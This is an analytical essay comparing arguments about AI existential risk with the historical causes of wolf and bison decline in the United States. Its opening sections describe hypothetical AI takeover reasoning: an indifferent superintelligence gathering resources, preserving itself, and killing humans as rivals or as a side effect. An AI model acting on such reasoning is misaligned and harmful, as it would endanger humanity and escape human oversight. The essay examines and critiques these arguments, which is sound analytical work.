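# What the causes of large-mammal decline show about the danger from indifferent AI

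## The comparison between animals and people, and the terms it needs

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humanity's future with what has happened to other animals. Humans drove many less capable species to extinction while pursuing things such as food, farmland and money, and mostly bore the animals no ill will. They argue that an AI system far more capable than any human could destroy humanity in the same way. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that guests on political podcasts keep using the comparison. Brock traces it to a 2015 radio interview in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do.

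In November 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay sceptical of forecasts of AI doom. It begins with a passage from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people, then finds them "too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

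Animals died out for several reasons, though, and people who make the comparison usually leave those reasons out. Ranchers killed wolves to protect livestock. Hide hunters killed bison to sell the skins. Farmers ploughed the land that wild herds grazed, and fishing crews drowned porpoises in nets set for fish. When people say an AI could destroy humanity "as humans destroyed other animals", it matters which case they mean, because each gives the killer a different reason to continue or to stop.

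### Three published versions

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist in April 2023, that humans' cognitive abilities let them outcompete other species for resources, which led to many extinctions, and that AI systems could likewise deprive people of the resources they need to survive. Krueger's "less abstract" concern is that AI could displace humans economically and, by manipulating them, politically. Krueger answers the objection that humans would stay in charge of their tools by saying that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

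AI Impacts, a research group, includes a more formal version, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, in its list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The first premise is that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it because they are more cognitively capable. The inference is that if another "species" with superior abilities appears, it will decide what happens from then on instead of humans, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost. The remaining premise is that AI will be that species. The conclusion concerns who decides what happens, so it can hold even if nobody dies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quote, likes the argument but calls it "very far from airtight" and uses it as an intuition pump, a picture that helps people see why they might worry.

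The physicist Max Tegmark gives the version of the comparison that relies most on indifference. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) uses the example of the West African black rhino. He argues that the people who wiped it out were smarter than the rhino and had other plans for its "habitats and horns", but were not "rhino-haters". In the same way, he argues, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human level, would most probably kill people as a "banal side effect" of something else.

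Tegmark's few lines contain three different causes of death. Someone who wants a rhino's habitat would be content if the rhino moved away, someone who wants its horn needs the rhino, and someone who kills it as a side effect wants nothing from it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, groups its examples just as loosely under indifference: pigs kept in cramped cages because people like bacon, sea minks that hunters wiped out, and an anthill in the path of a new motorway. The pigs fit poorly with the other two because farming treats them badly but keeps breeding more of them.

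### What "indifferent" means for an AI

An *indifferent optimizer* is an agent that pursues a goal effectively and gives no weight, for or against, to the welfare of those its actions affect. A small formula makes "no weight" exact. Suppose that an agent always picks the action with the highest value of

G + w × W

where G measures how well the agent achieves its goal, W measures the welfare of everyone else whom the action touches, and w is the weight that the agent gives to that welfare. A kind agent has a w above zero and a malicious agent has a w below zero. For an indifferent optimizer, w is zero. Such an agent may still know a great deal about the welfare of others and make use of it, as a trapper makes use of what wolves like to eat.

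The best-known statement of the idea is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* quotes his line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The first half of the line sets w at zero, and the second half adds the separate claim that using up people would raise G. Humans fit the definition only loosely, since many people care about animals and some have hated wolves.

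The argument from indifference to danger needs two further ideas. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a capable system could have almost any goal. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, which leaves open what those goals are. A chess program shows the separation on a small scale. One part works out which positions each move could lead to, and another part scores those positions. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would play with the same skill to lose. In Bostrom's example, which Eden quotes, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and its intelligence never gives it a reason to want something better.

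The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely, and developers do try to train their systems to have goals that people would approve of. In *The problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, argues further that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. But that is little evidence about which goals it would have unless training picks among the possible ones more or less at random. Tegmark worries instead that a good goal might not last. An AI built to send as many souls as possible to heaven might discover that there are no souls, and nobody can say what it would pursue after that.

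The other idea is that very different goals make the same few things useful. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants only because it helps to achieve something else. Tegmark, who credits the argument to a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom's later work, illustrates it with a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot cannot save sheep after a bomb destroys it, so it has reason to avoid bombs. It also has reason to explore, because there may be a shorter path to the pasture. If it explores thoroughly, it finds two things worth having, a potion that makes it faster and a gun that will shoot the wolf. Nobody programmed the robot to protect itself or to gather resources. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal was to play the board game Go as well as possible would have reason to rebuild the solar system as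 a computer.

Energy and materials are the clearest cases, and people live among both. According to *But why would the AI kill us*, the sun's having far more energy than all life on Earth would not help humanity. An indifferent agent can take the sun's energy, which would freeze the Earth, and also burn the living world for fuel, as long as burning it yields more energy than collecting it takes. Safety from rivals is also useful to the agent, because a rival with other goals could stop it from reaching its own.

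How far this reasoning applies to real systems is open to dispute. Eden points out that Omohundro's argument covers only systems that improve themselves and maximise some quantity, under particular conditions such as market competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but denies that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene. A system with a modest goal and a firm limit on what it may use would have little reason to take anyone's land. Still, the argument that wrong goals lead to dangerous means is common in the debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, that led from misaligned goals (goals that conflict with human welfare) through self-preservation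 and the gathering of resources to human extinction. Only six chains, from four speakers, relied on the gap in intelligence alone, the part of the argument that the comparison with animals illustrates best.

### Four causes of decline

Most of what people have done to populations of large mammals falls under four headings.

| Cause | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat removal | Killing animals because their being alive costs the killer something | Ranchers shoot and poison wolves that eat livestock |
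| Harvest | Killing animals because their bodies are worth something | Hunters kill bison for their hides |
| Habitat conversion | Putting the land, water or food that a species lives on to another use | Farmers plough up grazing land |
| Side effect | Harm to a species that serves no purpose of those who cause it | Porpoises drown in nets that crews set for fish |

We can sort the causes of decline by asking whether the people responsible would have gained, lost or not noticed if the species had vanished overnight, without effort or expense on anyone's part.

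Ranchers would have gained from the animals' disappearance, since they paid for traps, poison and bounties to bring it about. Hide hunters would have lost, because the hides would have vanished with the bison. A fishing crew that catches a porpoise species only by accident would not have noticed its disappearance, except perhaps by having fewer torn nets to mend. Habitat conversion lies between "gained a little" and "not noticed". A farmer who wants grassland for its soil will plough it whether or not antelope live there. If the antelope had already gone, the farmer would at most save the cost of a fence and some trampled crops.

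In terms of the formula, the question is what would happen to G if the species disappeared. The question doesn't involve w, so it can be used to classify the actions of people who loved animals, hated them or never thought about them. The answer also indicates who has a reason to kill the last animals. The last wolf in a county can still kill sheep. Hunters can get one hide from the last bison now, or many hides later if they leave a herd alone, although that did not stop the hide trade. A fishing crew has no more reason to kill or spare the last porpoise than the first, and whether it lives depends on where the nets happen to be.

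The question applies to the people who kill the animals and to their reasons, so one species can appear under several headings. If rhinos died out, a poacher who sells their horn would be worse off, while a farmer on the edge of their range might be slightly better off.

Sorting by intention would give different groups. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill. They then divide the intended cases by whether the intention was held by states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. This is useful for studying whom to restrain. Applied to the animals, it would group wolves with bison, since people killed both on purpose, and would hide the difference between ranchers, who wanted no wolves, and hide hunters, who depended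 on there being more bison.

An indifferent optimizer is indifferent only to the *welfare* of others. Their existence can still help or hinder it, and if G would be higher without them, it has a reason to get rid of them even if it has no feeling about them. Threat removal can therefore come from indifference in this sense, although in everyday speech nobody would call a rancher who sets out to kill every wolf in the county indifferent to wolves. Yudkowsky seems to have such deliberate removal in mind when he says, in a remark from the podcast Hard Fork reported by the news summary *Forget woke chatbots*, that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect".

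*But why would the AI kill us* gives such a reason. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. According to the post, killing people would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it builds from whatever they create next. The AI would be weighing these options as a rancher weighs hunting wolves against guarding sheep, and either could turn out to be easier. If it could easily prevent people from building a rival, it would gain much less from killing them. The post doesn't estimate how hard it would be to kill people or to protect against what they might build.

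### Decline, extirpation and extinction

*Decline* is a fall in a population's numbers. *Extirpation* is the loss of a species from one region while it survives elsewhere. *Extinction* is the death of the last member of a species. Wolves were extirpated from most of the United States but survived in Canada, and bison declined almost to extinction.

People who use the comparison often shift from one of these terms to another. Tegmark begins with the extinction of the West African black rhino and, a few sentences later, mentions "the other 83%" of wild mammals that humans have "killed off". The 83% is an estimate of the decline in the total mass of wild mammals, and most of the species affected still exist. The West African black rhino was a subspecies, and black rhinos still live in eastern and southern Africa, so for the species as a whole its loss was an extirpation.

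An 83% decline in the human population would mean nearly seven billion deaths, but the more than one billion survivors might recover, which extinction would make impossible. Evidence that a more capable species usually causes declines in others is therefore weaker support for a forecast of human extinction than it first appears.

The extinctions that fit the comparison best are mostly prehistoric. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, another forum post, bases its argument on the large mammals that died out soon after humans reached new continents and islands, and notes that Africa, where such animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer. There is no written record of why hunters killed these animals, or of whether hunting was the main cause of extinction in each place. Bounty laws, account books and the killers' own words show what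 the people who killed wolves and bison wanted, but some wolves and bison survived.

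## Wolves and the killing of predators for bounties

When European settlers arrived, wolves lived in almost every part of what is now the United States. By about 1950 they were gone from nearly all of the lower 48 states. PBS's *Wolf Wars* places the survivors in northeastern Minnesota and Michigan. Ranchers, state governments and eventually the federal government had set out to eliminate wolves, which makes this a clear case of threat removal. Montana is a good place to follow the campaign because officials there kept a ledger of the wolves they paid bounties for.

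### Wolves as fur

People in Montana first killed wolves in large numbers for their fur. Curnow (1969), in *The History of the Eradication of the Wolf in Montana*, a master's thesis drawing on company ledgers and state bounty books, found that the American Fur Company's outfit on the upper Missouri shipped 20 wolf pelts in 1850 and more than 3,000 in 1853. After prospectors found gold in 1862, the territory filled with wagon drivers and dock hands who had no work once snow closed the roads. Some became "wolfers". A wolfer bought strychnine on credit in the autumn, shot a buffalo every three or four miles, poisoned the carcasses and returned every day or two to skin whatever had died. One carcass could kill up to a hundred wolves. By 1873 a good pelt sold for $2.50. Supplies for a season cost $120 to $200, and an average winter brought in $1,000 to $1,500.

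Nobody knows how many wolves died in these years. Curnow suggests more than 100,000 a year between 1870 and 1877, while *EXTRA! Montana Newspapers Stories 1864-1922* (2017) gives a total of 34,000 for northern Montana and southern Alberta from 1871 to 1875. The lower figure is easier to believe. Szymonek (2020), in *Persecuting Predators*, puts Montana's entire wolf population in 1800 at no more than 200,000, and Curnow thinks wolf numbers were rising from 1875 to 1883 because buffalo hunters left so much meat on the ground.

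Wolfers would have lost their winter income if the wolves had disappeared, so they were harvesting wolves. Within about ten years, people were using the same poison to remove wolves as a threat. By 1884 hunters had killed almost all the buffalo, ranchers had moved hundreds of thousands of cattle onto the same grass, and the wolves were eating the cattle.

At first the ranchers hardly minded losing cattle to predators. Granville Stuart, a pioneer rancher, reported in 1881 that predators had taken 5% of the herd, Indians another 5% and storms 3%. Owners saw their cattle only three or four times a year and often could not tell what had killed a dead animal. The winter of 1886–87 killed most of the cattle in some districts, and afterwards ranchers fenced their land, kept the herds closer to home and counted nearly every animal. Curnow argues that they noticed how many they were losing to wolves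 only after these changes, so part of their new alarm came from counting more carefully.

### What Montana paid

A bounty is a payment for each animal a hunter can prove he has killed. Curnow dates the first North American bounty law to 1630, in New England. Governments elsewhere paid bounties on other predators, including the thylacine, a Tasmanian marsupial that is now extinct. Montana's legislature passed its first workable bounty law in 1883, in a session so friendly to ranchers that people called it the "cowboy legislature". The law offered a dollar per wolf. The hunter brought in the skin, and an official punched a hole in each ear so that nobody could claim for it again, then returned it to the hunter to sell.

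In 1887 a special session of the legislature repealed the whole law because of its cost, but wolves accounted for little of that cost. Earlier that year legislators had added ground squirrels and prairie dogs to the list, and within months hunters had claimed $61,721 in bounties on about 900,000 of them. Bounties on wolves, bears, coyotes and mountain lions together had cost $12,049 in 1884. Szymonek blames the repeal on the number of wolves that hunters turned in, but Curnow's count from the bounty books for 1886, 2,587 wolves at a dollar each, makes that very unlikely.

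The legislature restored the bounty in 1891 and then kept raising it. The counts are Curnow's.

| Year of law | Price of an adult wolf | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | $1 | 5,450 wolves in 1884, then 2,224 in 1885 |
| 1891 | $2 | The 1893 legislature voted no money for it |
| 1895 | $3 | 5,866 wolves in 1896 |
| 1899 | $5 | 3,832 wolves in 1900 |
| 1905 | $10 | 1,743 wolves in 1906, down from 3,701 in 1904 |
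| 1911 | $15 | 1,233 wolves in 1912 |

Ranchers won these increases by lobbying with poor figures. In 1894 a state bureau asked stock owners about their losses to predators. The reported losses averaged 22.5% of all calves and ran as high as 51.66%, and even counties with hardly any wolves left reported losing 2%. Curnow doubts that the industry could have survived such losses for more than a year or two, and notes that the reports of heavy losses stopped almost as soon as the bounty rose in 1895. In 1888 one newspaper had argued that the old bounty had saved $956,920 worth of livestock for $46,175 in payments, assuming that each dead predator would otherwise have killed one animal worth $40.

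Still, many ranchers believed their own figures and spent their own money accordingly. An association in the Sun River country paid $20 for each adult wolf on top of the state's bounty, one in Carbon County paid $25, and cattlemen on the Teton River paid up to $50. They also had a good reason to want the state to pay, since a rancher who hired a hunter bore the whole cost but protected the neighbours' calves too. Mine owners, who had no calves, feared that they would pay through their taxes, and legislators from the mining districts blocked the ranchers' bills in 1889 and 1893. After the state began taxing livestock in 1901 to cover the bounty, ranchers in valleys with few wolves complained as well.

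By Curnow's count, the territory and then the state paid $342,764 for 80,730 wolves between 1883 and 1918. Other historians give different totals, and Szymonek cites one of more than 111,000 wolves over forty years. Wyoming ran a similar scheme and had paid $67,866 for 20,819 wolves by 1910, according to the Lovell Chronicle's *When Wyoming won the wolf war*.

These totals include some wolves from outside Montana and some animals that were not wolves. The state at one time accepted a scalp as proof of a kill. According to *April 24 on this day in Montana history* (2012), some claimants bought scalps from furriers in Chicago, who needed only the rest of the skin, and by 1895 Montana was demanding the full pelt "from nose to tail". Honest hunters objected that a poisoned wolf might travel some way before it died, and that the scalp was often all they could save by the time they found it. Hunters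 also brought in wolves from other states, and careless inspectors paid for dog skins. In 1891 the rancher James Fergus was paying $4 for a wolf and $1 for a coyote, so anyone who passed off a coyote's pelt as a young wolf's gained an extra $3. Nobody knows how many claims were false, but each one makes the wolves look more numerous than they were.

### Why a fixed price leaves survivors

Suppose that N wolves live in a district and that a full-time hunter kills a share q of them each week. The hunter kills q × N wolves a week and, at a price of p for each, earns p × q × N. Let c be the cost of a week's hunting, including the wages the hunter could have earned at something else. Hunting pays as long as p × q × N is larger than c, and it stops paying when the number of wolves has fallen to

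N = c / (p × q)

In an invented example, hunting costs $50 a week and a hunter kills one in every thousand wolves each week (q = 0.001). A $5 bounty then leaves 10,000 wolves alive, and a $15 bounty leaves about 3,300. The state would have to offer $500 a head to make the last hundred worth hunting, and $50,000 for the last wolf. The bounty must double each time the number of wolves halves. If it stays the same, the hunters find other work and the remaining wolves breed.

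A rancher who pays a bounty wants every wolf gone, but the hunter he pays is harvesting wolves and would be out of a job without them. Thomas Power, who spoke in favor of a new bounty at the stock growers' meeting of 1888, had both interests. He owned cattle and complained about the calves he lost, but his company also shipped wolf skins by the thousand.

The formula simplifies how wolves were actually hunted. More than 80% of the entries in Montana's bounty books are for fewer than five pelts, so most claimants can't have been making a living from wolves. A cowboy who came across a wolf while looking after cattle had spent nothing on searching for it, so his c was close to zero and the wolf was worth shooting however few were left.

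The wolves also became harder to kill, which lowered q. By 1894 wolfers were saying that everyone should stop using poison for at least three years, because the surviving wolves distrusted anything they found dead on the range. Curnow thinks the wolves were avoiding the smell of the men who had set the bait. Hunters tried packs of dogs, which were expensive and seldom caught much.

Killing pups worked far better. For several weeks in spring a mother stays with her litter while the rest of the pack hunts nearby, so a cluster of dead calves shows roughly where the den is. In 1901 the legislature raised the bounty on a pup to $5, the same as for an adult, and over the next nine months hunters turned in 3,938 pups and 1,403 adults. Curnow considers this the most effective weapon the ranchers ever had, because the wolves could no longer replace their losses. It was also expensive. The state's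 payments for all predators reached $158,107 in 1902, the most in any year of the scheme, and in 1903 the legislature cut the bounty on a pup to $3.

In 1905 the state told its veterinarian to infect captive wolves and coyotes with mange, a skin disease caused by mites, and release them in eight counties to infect the rest. This needed no hunters, and because the disease would spread by itself, each extra wolf it killed would cost nothing, so the formula's stopping point would not apply. But wolf packs keep away from one another, and Curnow argues that an infected pack was likely to die before it could pass the mites on. The releases continued until at least 1916, when a leading cattleman told the stock growers that he could find no good evidence that the releases worked.

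### Wolves and cougars under the same system

Montana also paid bounties for cougars, so the two species can be roughly compared. *Rates and Spatial Patterns of Decline in Historical Cougar and Wolf Populations* (Nesslage, Wilberg and Riley, 2006) fitted generalized linear models, a family of regression methods, to county bounty records from 1902 to 1920 to estimate how fast payments fell. The records included 33,121 payments for wolves and 1,457 for cougars. Wolf payments fell by 15% a year up to 1910 and by 33% a year from 1911 to 1920. Cougar payments fell by 7% a year over the whole period.

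If wolf payments fell 15% a year, they would be at about 27% of their 1902 level by 1910. Cougar payments, falling 7% a year, would not reach that point until 1920. At a 33% annual decline, fewer than three payments in a hundred would be left after another nine years.

Wolves and cougars were concentrated in different parts of Montana. An appendix to *1884-1931 bounty kills of wolves and Cougars in Montana* (2010) totals the bounty payments by county from 1900. It lists 5,530 wolves and four cougars for Custer County, on the eastern plains, and 508 wolves and 791 cougars for Flathead County, in the mountainous northwest. Nesslage and colleagues found that wolves first retreated towards the eastern prairie and then, in their last decade, collapsed everywhere at about the same rate. Cougars declined evenly across the state and survived in the rugged northwest.

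Nesslage and colleagues suggest that cougars survived because they lived far from dense settlement and spreading farms. They also offer two explanations for the faster decline in wolves after 1910. Bounties had risen, and wolves were in more conflict with people and livestock, or people thought they were. Either or both may have led hunters to try harder to kill the last wolves.

The records do not show how much the money mattered. Montana set one price for the whole state, so comparing counties cannot separate the effect of a higher bounty from the effects of other changes at the same time. After Congress enlarged the homestead grant in 1909, farmers ploughed up thousands of acres of grazing land in eastern Montana and settled in many of the places where wolves had their dens. This habitat conversion came at almost the same time as the $15 bounty.

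Price alone can't explain why wolves fared worse than cougars, though. According to *Dynamics of early wolf and cougar eradication efforts in Montana* (Riley, Nesslage and Maurer, 2004), the state paid $7 for a cougar and $5 for an adult wolf in 1902, and did not pay more for wolves until about 1912. By then, wolf payments were already falling twice as fast as cougar payments. Ranchers' private bounties may partly explain why wolves fared worse, since those I have described were mostly for wolves.

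The number of bounty payments is also an imperfect measure of the number of wolves. Riley and colleagues had no data on how many people were hunting or for how long, and payments can fall because wolves have died or because hunters have given up when wolves are scarce. The payments offer weak evidence that some hunters did give up. They fell quickly from a peak of 4,116 in 1903 until 1909, rose for a few years from 1911, around the time the bounty went up to $15, and then fell again until the last one in 1927. The higher bounty could have caused the rise by making scarce wolves worth hunting again, but the increase of 1905 was not followed by a similar rise.

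### Hunters on a salary

In 1915 Congress began paying for its own hunters. In *Destruction of Predatory Animals for Suppression of Rabies*, McAdoo (1916) forwarded a letter from the secretary of agriculture, D. F. Houston, explaining the arrangement. Congress had set aside at least $125,000 for destroying wolves and other predators on national forests and public land. The Biological Survey, the department's wildlife bureau, divided the western states into districts, each with an inspector in charge of hunters and trappers. Houston wanted another $75,000 because rabies was spreading among coyotes and wolves in the Northwest and had reached people and livestock.

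A salaried hunter earns the same whether or not he catches anything, so hunting keeps paying him however few wolves are left. *Federal Plan to Wipe Out Predatory Beasts Succeeds* (Binus, 2005) summarises a 1917 newspaper article in which A. F. Averill, the Biological Survey's chief inspector for Oregon and Washington, argued for salaries over bounties, which he considered an inefficient way to exterminate predators. The Biological Survey (1922) described what salaried hunters could do. After ranchers in Arizona telegraphed for help, an inspector and a hunter laid a line of poison that killed three wolves within days. The hunter stayed and trapped the other four, finishing off the pack within a month. Near Custer, South Dakota, a government hunter trapped a wolf that a local bounty of $500 had failed to bring in. Ranchers blamed it for killing $25,000 worth of cattle over seven years.

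An employer who pays hunters a salary and compares costs with benefits also has a stopping point, which can be found by replacing the bounty in the formula with the damage that one animal does. *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals*, a U.S. Department of Agriculture press release from about 1921, put the damage from one wolf at $1,000 worth of livestock. In 1907 the government had paid two hunters in Wyoming $60 a month, plus any bounties they could collect. At that wage, a hunter who took a whole year to catch one wolf would cost $720, which is still less than the department's estimate of the damage. Wages had probably risen by 1921, and the department had an interest in a high estimate, but the gap between $60 a month and $1,000 a wolf leaves a lot of room for both.

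Federal hunters and their state partners killed 3,630 wolves in the first six years, not counting poisoned animals that nobody found. Curnow concludes that bounties and settlement had nearly eliminated Montana's wolves before the Survey arrived, and that few of the 1,095 wolves its hunters killed nationwide in their first year were killed in Montana. The salaried hunters mattered most for killing the last and wariest wolves, which bounty hunters would have left alone at any ordinary price.

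By this stage, people were killing wolves partly out of hatred. In 1898 the Montana photographer and rancher Evelyn Cameron, whose diaries Szymonek studied, wrote that one cattle outfit had ordered its men to kill every wolf they saw or kill their horses trying. Curnow calls the ranchers' hostility nearly pathological and points out that it did not fade as their losses did. Wolves accounted for only about 15% of Montana's bounty spending, yet nearly all the complaints were about them. It is hard to say how much the killing depended on hatred. If a wolf really did $1,000 of damage, an employer with no feelings about wolves would have paid to kill almost all of them. If the true figure was a small fraction of that, such an employer would have stopped sooner, and some wolves would have survived because hunting them cost more than it saved.

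### The coyote

The same government hunters killed 133,604 coyotes in those six years, about 37 for every wolf, and coyotes were still plentiful. The Biological Survey (1931) said that many people who knew the coyote's habits could not imagine anyone ever exterminating it. During the twentieth century, despite bounties, traps and poison, coyotes spread from the western half of the continent to the Atlantic coast.

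A coyote can live on rodents and carrion, even close to towns, so it depends less than a wolf does on calves or on country without people. The campaign against wolves may also have helped coyotes by removing an enemy. In Yellowstone National Park, coyote numbers fell by about half in the two years after wolves returned in the 1990s. There was also less reason to hunt down the last coyote in a district. The department estimated that one coyote did $50 of damage, less than a month's pay for one of the Wyoming hunters, and that one wolf did twenty times as much.

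The department's estimate for a cougar was $1,000, as high as for a wolf, yet cougars survived in Montana. Hunters turned in fewer and fewer of them until 1930, but claimed bounties on 167 in 1961 and 1962. So a strong grievance did not wipe out an animal that had mountains to retreat to, nor did hunting on an enormous scale wipe out one that could live almost anywhere and did little damage. The wolf had none of these advantages. Ranchers wanted it gone badly enough to raise the bounty as it became rare, and then to have the government pay men who would hunt it without a bounty. It lived mostly on open prairie that ranchers and farmers wanted, and it had to stay beside its den every spring. Wolves survived in Canada and northern Minnesota, where there was more forest and less livestock.

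## Bison and killing for hides

Hunters killed bison mainly for their hides, which tanneries made into industrial leather, rather than for bounties. The killing went much faster than the campaign against wolves. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, estimates that 25 to 30 million bison lived in North America in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to clear them from the country east of the Mississippi. After the Civil War, 10 to 15 million still lived on the Great Plains. Nearly all of those died within little more than ten years, and by the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild bison remained there.

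The historian Andrew Isenberg gives similar figures in an interview for the BackStory podcast episode *Millions Of Bison Once Roamed The Great Plains. So What Happened?*. He says a few thousand white hide hunters killed about 12 to 15 million bison in 10 to 15 years, which is several thousand per hunter.

### From robes to leather

Before 1871 a dead bison was worth little for most of the year. Traders wanted robes, which are winter skins with the thick hair still on, and Native women prepared these slowly by hand, using the animal's brains and fat. Bison had good enough coats for only about three months of the year, and those on the southern plains seldom grew them at all. Hunters could sell the meat, but in warm weather it spoiled on the way to market.

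In 1870 or 1871 tanners in England and Germany worked out how to turn bison hides into useful leather. According to Taylor, the Times of London reported in August 1872 that New York tanners had tried to soften the hides and failed. Several bales then went to England, and buyers there ordered 10,000 more. George "Hodoo" Brown, a meat hunter, heard about the new trade at Fort Wallace in May 1871. When he complained that his meat was going bad, other hunters suggested he take the skins instead and told him that a dealer in Leavenworth, Kansas, would send a cheque for them. He skinned bison on his next trip.

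Bison hides were thicker than cattle hides and, according to a review of Isenberg's work in The New York Review of Books, made stronger belts for connecting steam engines to factory machines. Others became boot soles. According to the review, the demand came from industrial America, while Taylor attributes most of it to Europe. Taylor's evidence is good for the early years, when American hide exports to England rose from about $50,000 a year to more than $2 million in 1873, but weaker for the later ones. A trade journal that Taylor quotes reported in January 1878 that few bison hides still went to Europe and that a large tannery in Cincinnati relied on them.

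Isenberg also points to the powerful, accurate rifles developed during the Civil War and to the railways that reached the plains in the late 1860s. Railways carried hides, but they can't have started the slaughter by themselves, because the Union Pacific reached Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 1867, four or five years before the slaughter began. The source notes to The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* cite work by the historian William Dobak as showing that railways may not have been essential to wiping out the bison.

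Hide hunting paid enough to draw men from other work. A typical crew had one shooter, two skinners and a cook. Taylor estimates that a good crew could kill and skin 60 bison a day, or 1,500 in a month of 25 working days, and earn $4,500 at $3 a hide. The same four men might have made $200 between them as cattle hands. The crew had to buy ammunition, wagons and tools out of the $4,300 difference.

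### Why nobody had a reason to stop

Hunters worked under *open access*, meaning that anyone could take from a population and nobody could keep others out. Suppose 2,000 hunters share a range, each is equally likely to find any given animal, and one of them has a cow in his sights. Her hide is worth $3 today. If he spares her, she may breed, and at the 20% annual growth rate that Taylor uses for a herd with plenty of grass, she and her descendants would be worth about $6 in four years. But the hunter has only one chance in 2,000 of collecting that money, so sparing her is worth about a third of a cent to him. He has reason to shoot even if he knows the herds are disappearing and is sorry about it.

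A single owner would have done a different sum. If the plains can feed C bison and S of them are alive, the herd grows each year by

r × S × (1 − S / C)

where r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. With r at 0.2 and C at 15 million, growth is fastest when S is 7.5 million. An owner could then kill 750,000 bison a year indefinitely, for $2.25 million in hides before costs. A few ranchers did catch live bison and breed them. For most people it was impractical, because the animals were hard to handle and needed enormous fenced pastures.

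Bison hide prices hardly moved, so the glut did not slow the trade by lowering prices, as gluts often do. Taylor estimates that hunters received $2.81 a hide in 1871, $2.74 in 1875 and $2.41 in 1882. Buyers could use heavy cattle hides instead, and the world's exporters shipped about 33 million hides a year. Even in 1875, when the United States may have exported a million bison hides, they were only 3 or 4% of the trade. The price also did not rise when bison ran short, so a merchant who watched only the price would not have known that the animals were nearly gone.

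Hunters killed bison until almost none were left, even though a steady hide price should have led them to stop sooner, just as bounty hunters gave up on the last wolves. A crew needed about 67 hides a month to earn as much as it could elsewhere. If its kills had fallen in proportion to the number of bison, it would have quit when about 4% were left, which is several hundred thousand animals. The most likely reason crews continued is that bison live in herds, so a crew that had searched for weeks could still kill dozens in a day once it found some.

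As bison became rare, the last animals also gained a value beyond that of ordinary hides. Prices for robes and mounted heads rose during the final years of the hunt. In 1886 William Hornaday, the Smithsonian Institution's chief taxidermist, went to Montana to kill some of the remaining bison for a museum display. He needed two expeditions, four months and the help of professional hunters to find enough.

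Some Native nations had both a reason and a legal claim to keep the hunters out. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2022) describes treaties of the late 1860s in which the Comanche, Kiowa, Cheyenne, Lakota and other nations gave up large territories in return for goods, yearly payments and protection of their exclusive right to hunt bison. Open access on the plains resulted partly from the United States breaking its promise to protect that right from hide hunters.

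The Sioux kept hunters off the northern plains by force, and hide hunting there was extremely dangerous while they were at war with the U.S. Army. The northern herd outlived the southern one, which was gone by 1879. Sitting Bull, who had led the Sioux resistance, surrendered in 1881. Hunting in the north peaked that year or the next, and the last hides went east in 1884. The Northern Pacific railway also reached Miles City, Montana, in 1881, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the Sioux. But boats had been carrying robes down the Missouri for decades, so hunters could have shipped hides before the railway came.

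### What the government wanted

Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in his report for 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Native people depend on farming. He also refused to stop hide hunters from entering Sioux land. The National Park Service's *What Happened to the Bison?* quotes him as saying, also in 1873, that "civilization of the Indian is impossible while buffalo remain on the plains".

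Members of Congress introduced several bills in the 1870s to protect the bison. Isenberg told BackStory that the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, founded just after the Civil War, had inspired the sponsors, one of whom compared killing a bison to shooting your mother's cow in the barnyard. In June 1874 both houses passed a bill that would have let only Native hunters kill female bison on federal land. President Ulysses Grant pocket-vetoed it by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned.

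Such a law would have been hard to enforce because the hunters worked far from anyone who could arrest them, as a writer in Harper's said of an earlier bill in 1866. Taylor replies that the government could have taxed the hides at the few ports through which most of them left. The government could also protect animals when it chose to, and it limited the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year.

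Historians disagree about whether officials did more than let the killing happen. Isenberg says in the interview that the government "commended the work of these hunters, but it didn't command it". Isenberg's earlier book, *The Destruction of the Bison* (2000), says that federal authorities supported the hunt as a way to force Native nations onto reservations. Both statements can be true, depending on what "supported" includes. The National Park Service goes further, saying in an article that the Army gave hide hunters free ammunition. That would be material help, but the article cites no document for it. The two works it lists are *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (Flores, 1991), which covers the southern plains from 1800 to 1850, and an article about buffalo on the Santa Fe Trail.

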